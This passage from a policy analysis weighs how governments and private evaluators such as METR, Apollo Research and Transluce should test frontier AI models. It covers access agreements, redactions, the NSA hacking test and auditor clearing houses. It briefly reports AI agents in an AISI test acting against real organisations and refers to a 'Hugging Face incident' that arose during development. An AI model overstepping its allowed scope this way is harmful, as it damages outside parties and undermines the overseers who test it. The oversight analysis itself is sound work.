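Events in 2026 weakened this premise. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning they write before answering), according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In the autumn, Anthropic gave a METR team much wider access and was also working with Accenture and SecureBio. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that same autumn. Developers will evidently trust several outside organisations at once, including ones that aren't part of government.

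AI companies don't trust all outside evaluators equally. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. OpenAI has given each of its assessors a separate subject, so they may not see how the problems fit together. A single public body might get a fuller view, but it can't count on companies to provide access. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from AISI earlier in the year.

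### Dangerous tests need secure sites

A laboratory that lets an AI agent attack networks, or tests whether a model can help make a weapon, needs strict security. That is a reason to have few such sites, but a country can have more than one. The United States has several outside the intelligence agencies, at research centres that already do secret work for the government. Concentrating the work doesn't guarantee security, as AISI found when agents in one of its tests acted against real organisations. A site that handled every developer's unreleased models would also be an obvious target for spies.

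Most tests don't need anything like this. For example, laboratory staff can safely ask the electricity chatbot about tariffs in an ordinary office. The four premises therefore justify at least one well-equipped public laboratory for dangerous tests of frontier models, but not making it the government's only source of expertise.

### The risks of relying on one body

If a government has only one tester, nobody else may notice its mistakes. Suppose a laboratory misses a serious fault in one model out of five. Two such laboratories working independently would both miss it in only one out of 25 (0.2² = 0.04). If they used the same tasks and software, they would tend to miss the same faults, so the second would add much less. Joint testing with other countries partly addresses this problem, provided the partners don't all copy one method.

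A single body is also easier to silence. When officials told the American centre to pause its public reports, no other federal tester was publishing evaluations of American models. The centre's senior officials now answer partly to the White House, and AISI is also close to the head of government. A law can protect a tester's independence, but American law has been moving away from such protection. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, argues that two Supreme Court decisions will seriously erode neutral oversight by federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies.

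Relying on developers' goodwill is a problem for both public and private testers. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that companies' voluntary openness was good but insufficient. Concentrating expertise in one body could make this reliance worse, because a body that is the government's only source of information has more to lose from a quarrel with a developer. A legal right of access, which a Commons committee wants for Britain, would be the most direct remedy.

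Personal ties and staff moves between testers and developers are another concern. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left for METR. METR told Curi that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. People in the field say former employees are well suited to the work because they know how the models behave.

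That reply is true, but it would also be true of accountants, who still face rules about whom they may audit. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a critic's essay, argues that METR couldn't meet those rules, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. A public body could impose waiting periods on people who join or leave, though strict ones would make it harder to recruit from a small field.

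The last objection is that a central laboratory is far from the places where people use AI. This objection also applies to private evaluators. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and ignore how often a model writes insecure software. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessments could neglect the harms that affect people most.

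### Tester or regulator

The best-developed British argument for a tester without enforcement powers is the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). It proposes making AISI an arm's-length body, one that the state funds but ministers don't run day to day. A law would give AISI operational freedom. AISI would develop test methods, support others' assessments and report publicly on whether companies comply, while existing regulators would do most of the enforcing. Until the law made their duties clear, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence.

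The proposal is meant to protect AISI from political control and preserve its good relations with developers. The Tony Blair Institute warns against delay, because the government once promised independence to another advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and never granted it. AISI is still part of a government department two years after the proposal.

The claim that enforcement powers would destroy AISI's trusted position is more doubtful. The Tony Blair Institute supports it by comparing AISI with respected measurement bodies that don't regulate. This shows that such bodies can earn trust, but not that regulators can't. A developer also has little reason to be more open with a tester that passes its evidence to a regulator than with the regulator itself. Contributors to the institute's paper included senior staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, companies that would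 have an interest in a tester without enforcement powers, though the contributors didn't necessarily endorse all of the paper.

No good comparison yet exists to settle the question. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and seek fines, but so far it has used its powers to ask for information. China's regulator gets access to every service it must approve, though it tests for different things. By contrast, the National Physical Laboratory measured police facial recognition well but had no way to stop police chiefs from going back to a less strict setting.

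A sensible compromise would give the tester a legal right to see models and publish its findings, and leave fines and sales bans to a regulator. Developers then couldn't refuse a test, and the testers wouldn't have to defend their own measurements while deciding on a penalty. The regulator would still need a few specialists of its own, or it would have to accept whatever the tester told it.

### Regulators that know the setting

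A medicines regulator is better placed than AISI to judge whether a wrong polyp count could harm a patient. The Tony Blair Institute makes this argument for all industry regulators, because many risks depend on who uses a model, for what purpose and inside which larger system. Regulators can also look at what happens after a product goes on sale, when users do things that no tester thought of.

The Tony Blair Institute reports that, as of 2024, the government had allocated these regulators £10 million to start building their AI skills, compared with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade. The institute also points out that some uses of AI, such as educational technology, have no regulator.

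The Tony Blair Institute suggests that regulators could share the tools AISI builds and the information it collects from developers, instead of each building a laboratory. For the hospital's application, AISI could explain how the underlying model tends to fail, and the medicines regulator could test whether those failures change a patient's treatment. Regulators would then need staff who can commission a test and understand the result, who are cheaper to employ than people who can break into a simulated network. The institute's paper doesn't estimate how many staff they would need.

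### Separating the standard from the check

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) plays a leading role in setting the classified hacking test and decides which models exceed its threshold. Mingyan Liu's paper for the Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the position to catch errors.

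Suppose the NSA allowed too few tokens in its test, and a dangerous model scored below the threshold as a result. If the agency repeated its own procedure to check the score, it would get the same wrong answer. An outside assessor with some freedom over the method might allow more tokens and discover the error. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously difficult to make evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, so such mistakes are a real danger.

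Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term agreements and already have secure facilities and technical staff. The agreements restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models.

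The centres would be less independent of the government than of developers. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the centres and already pays for much of their work. A centre might hesitate to tell an important customer that its test was wrong. Publishing at least the number of disagreements between the assessor and the agency would help outsiders see whether the check was working.

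Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost, and calls the cost manageable, but gives no figures. If an assessor needed ten of the 30 days the order allows the government, the NSA would have to finish its work in the other 20, work at the same time as the assessor or ask the developer to wait longer. The EU has separate bodies for writing standards and checking products, but slow drafting explains much of the delay to its rules for high-risk systems, so the delay is poor evidence of how much time separation alone would add.

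A government could also let outsiders check a standard by publishing it. Taylor wants the American centre to run a public set of frontier tests alongside the classified ones, beginning with biodefence, child safety and ways to identify AI-generated material. Taylor rejects the objection that this would show adversaries what to evade, arguing that governments publish their encryption algorithms and people trust them for that reason. The comparison is limited because a good encryption method stays secure after publication as long as users keep their keys secret, whereas a developer can train a model on published test questions. Publishing only the method and some sample tasks would avoid most of that problem.

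### A clearing house for auditors

Garcia and Siegel Singh's clearing house addresses a different weakness, which is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. Congress would create a federal body to accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. The closest precedent is company accounting, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors.

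Assigning auditors is the most useful part, because a company couldn't replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. The fee would also let new audit firms enter the market without first winning a contract from a developer. This would improve on the White House accord of September 2026, under which companies choose their own auditors.

The weak point is the opt-in fee. A company couldn't punish one auditor, but it could threaten to leave the whole scheme, and if it was one of the largest contributors, the clearing house would be under pressure to keep it happy. A compulsory fee would remove that threat. The clearing house would also be a federal body, so the president's appointees might influence which auditors it accredited. It also couldn't do much to make assignments neutral if only two or three firms were competent to audit a frontier model.

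California may offer an early test of the accreditation part. Stan reports that the California legislature has passed SB 813, which would require a state agency to certify independent organisations to verify frontier models by January 2028.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI late in 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this arrangement, arguing that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator that wanted this work, but the point is sound. A model can do damage while its developer is still training it or using it internally, before an evaluator who sees only the finished product can test it.

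The terms vary. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) describe the terms for Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for OpenAI.

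| Evaluator and company | Team | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed material on training, testing and internal use | OpenAI can request redactions, though not because a finding is unfavourable; restrictions on using what employees say |
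| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that are only for internal use |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.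 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

METR's first reports from inside Anthropic give some evidence of what outsiders can learn. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that could suppress unwelcome findings might have removed the one about the threshold. Anthropic did have a veto over an earlier and much lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), but made no redactions.

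METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers got the conclusions without it. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could say that the redactions mattered and describe them in general terms. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

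Transluce's restriction is more worrying, because it can't publish results about the internal models that could cause harm before release. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is supposed to be independent of the company's management, but it isn't a public authority.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Bank supervisors get their authority from the law, and a government could give evaluators legal backing too, by guaranteeing their access and requiring developers to send their unredacted reports to a public body such as AISI. Anthropic's reason for hiding evidence from its competitors doesn't apply to a government laboratory that can keep it confidential. AISI's staff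 could then question the evaluators and repeat a few of their tests, which would take far fewer people than placing an AISI team inside every developer.
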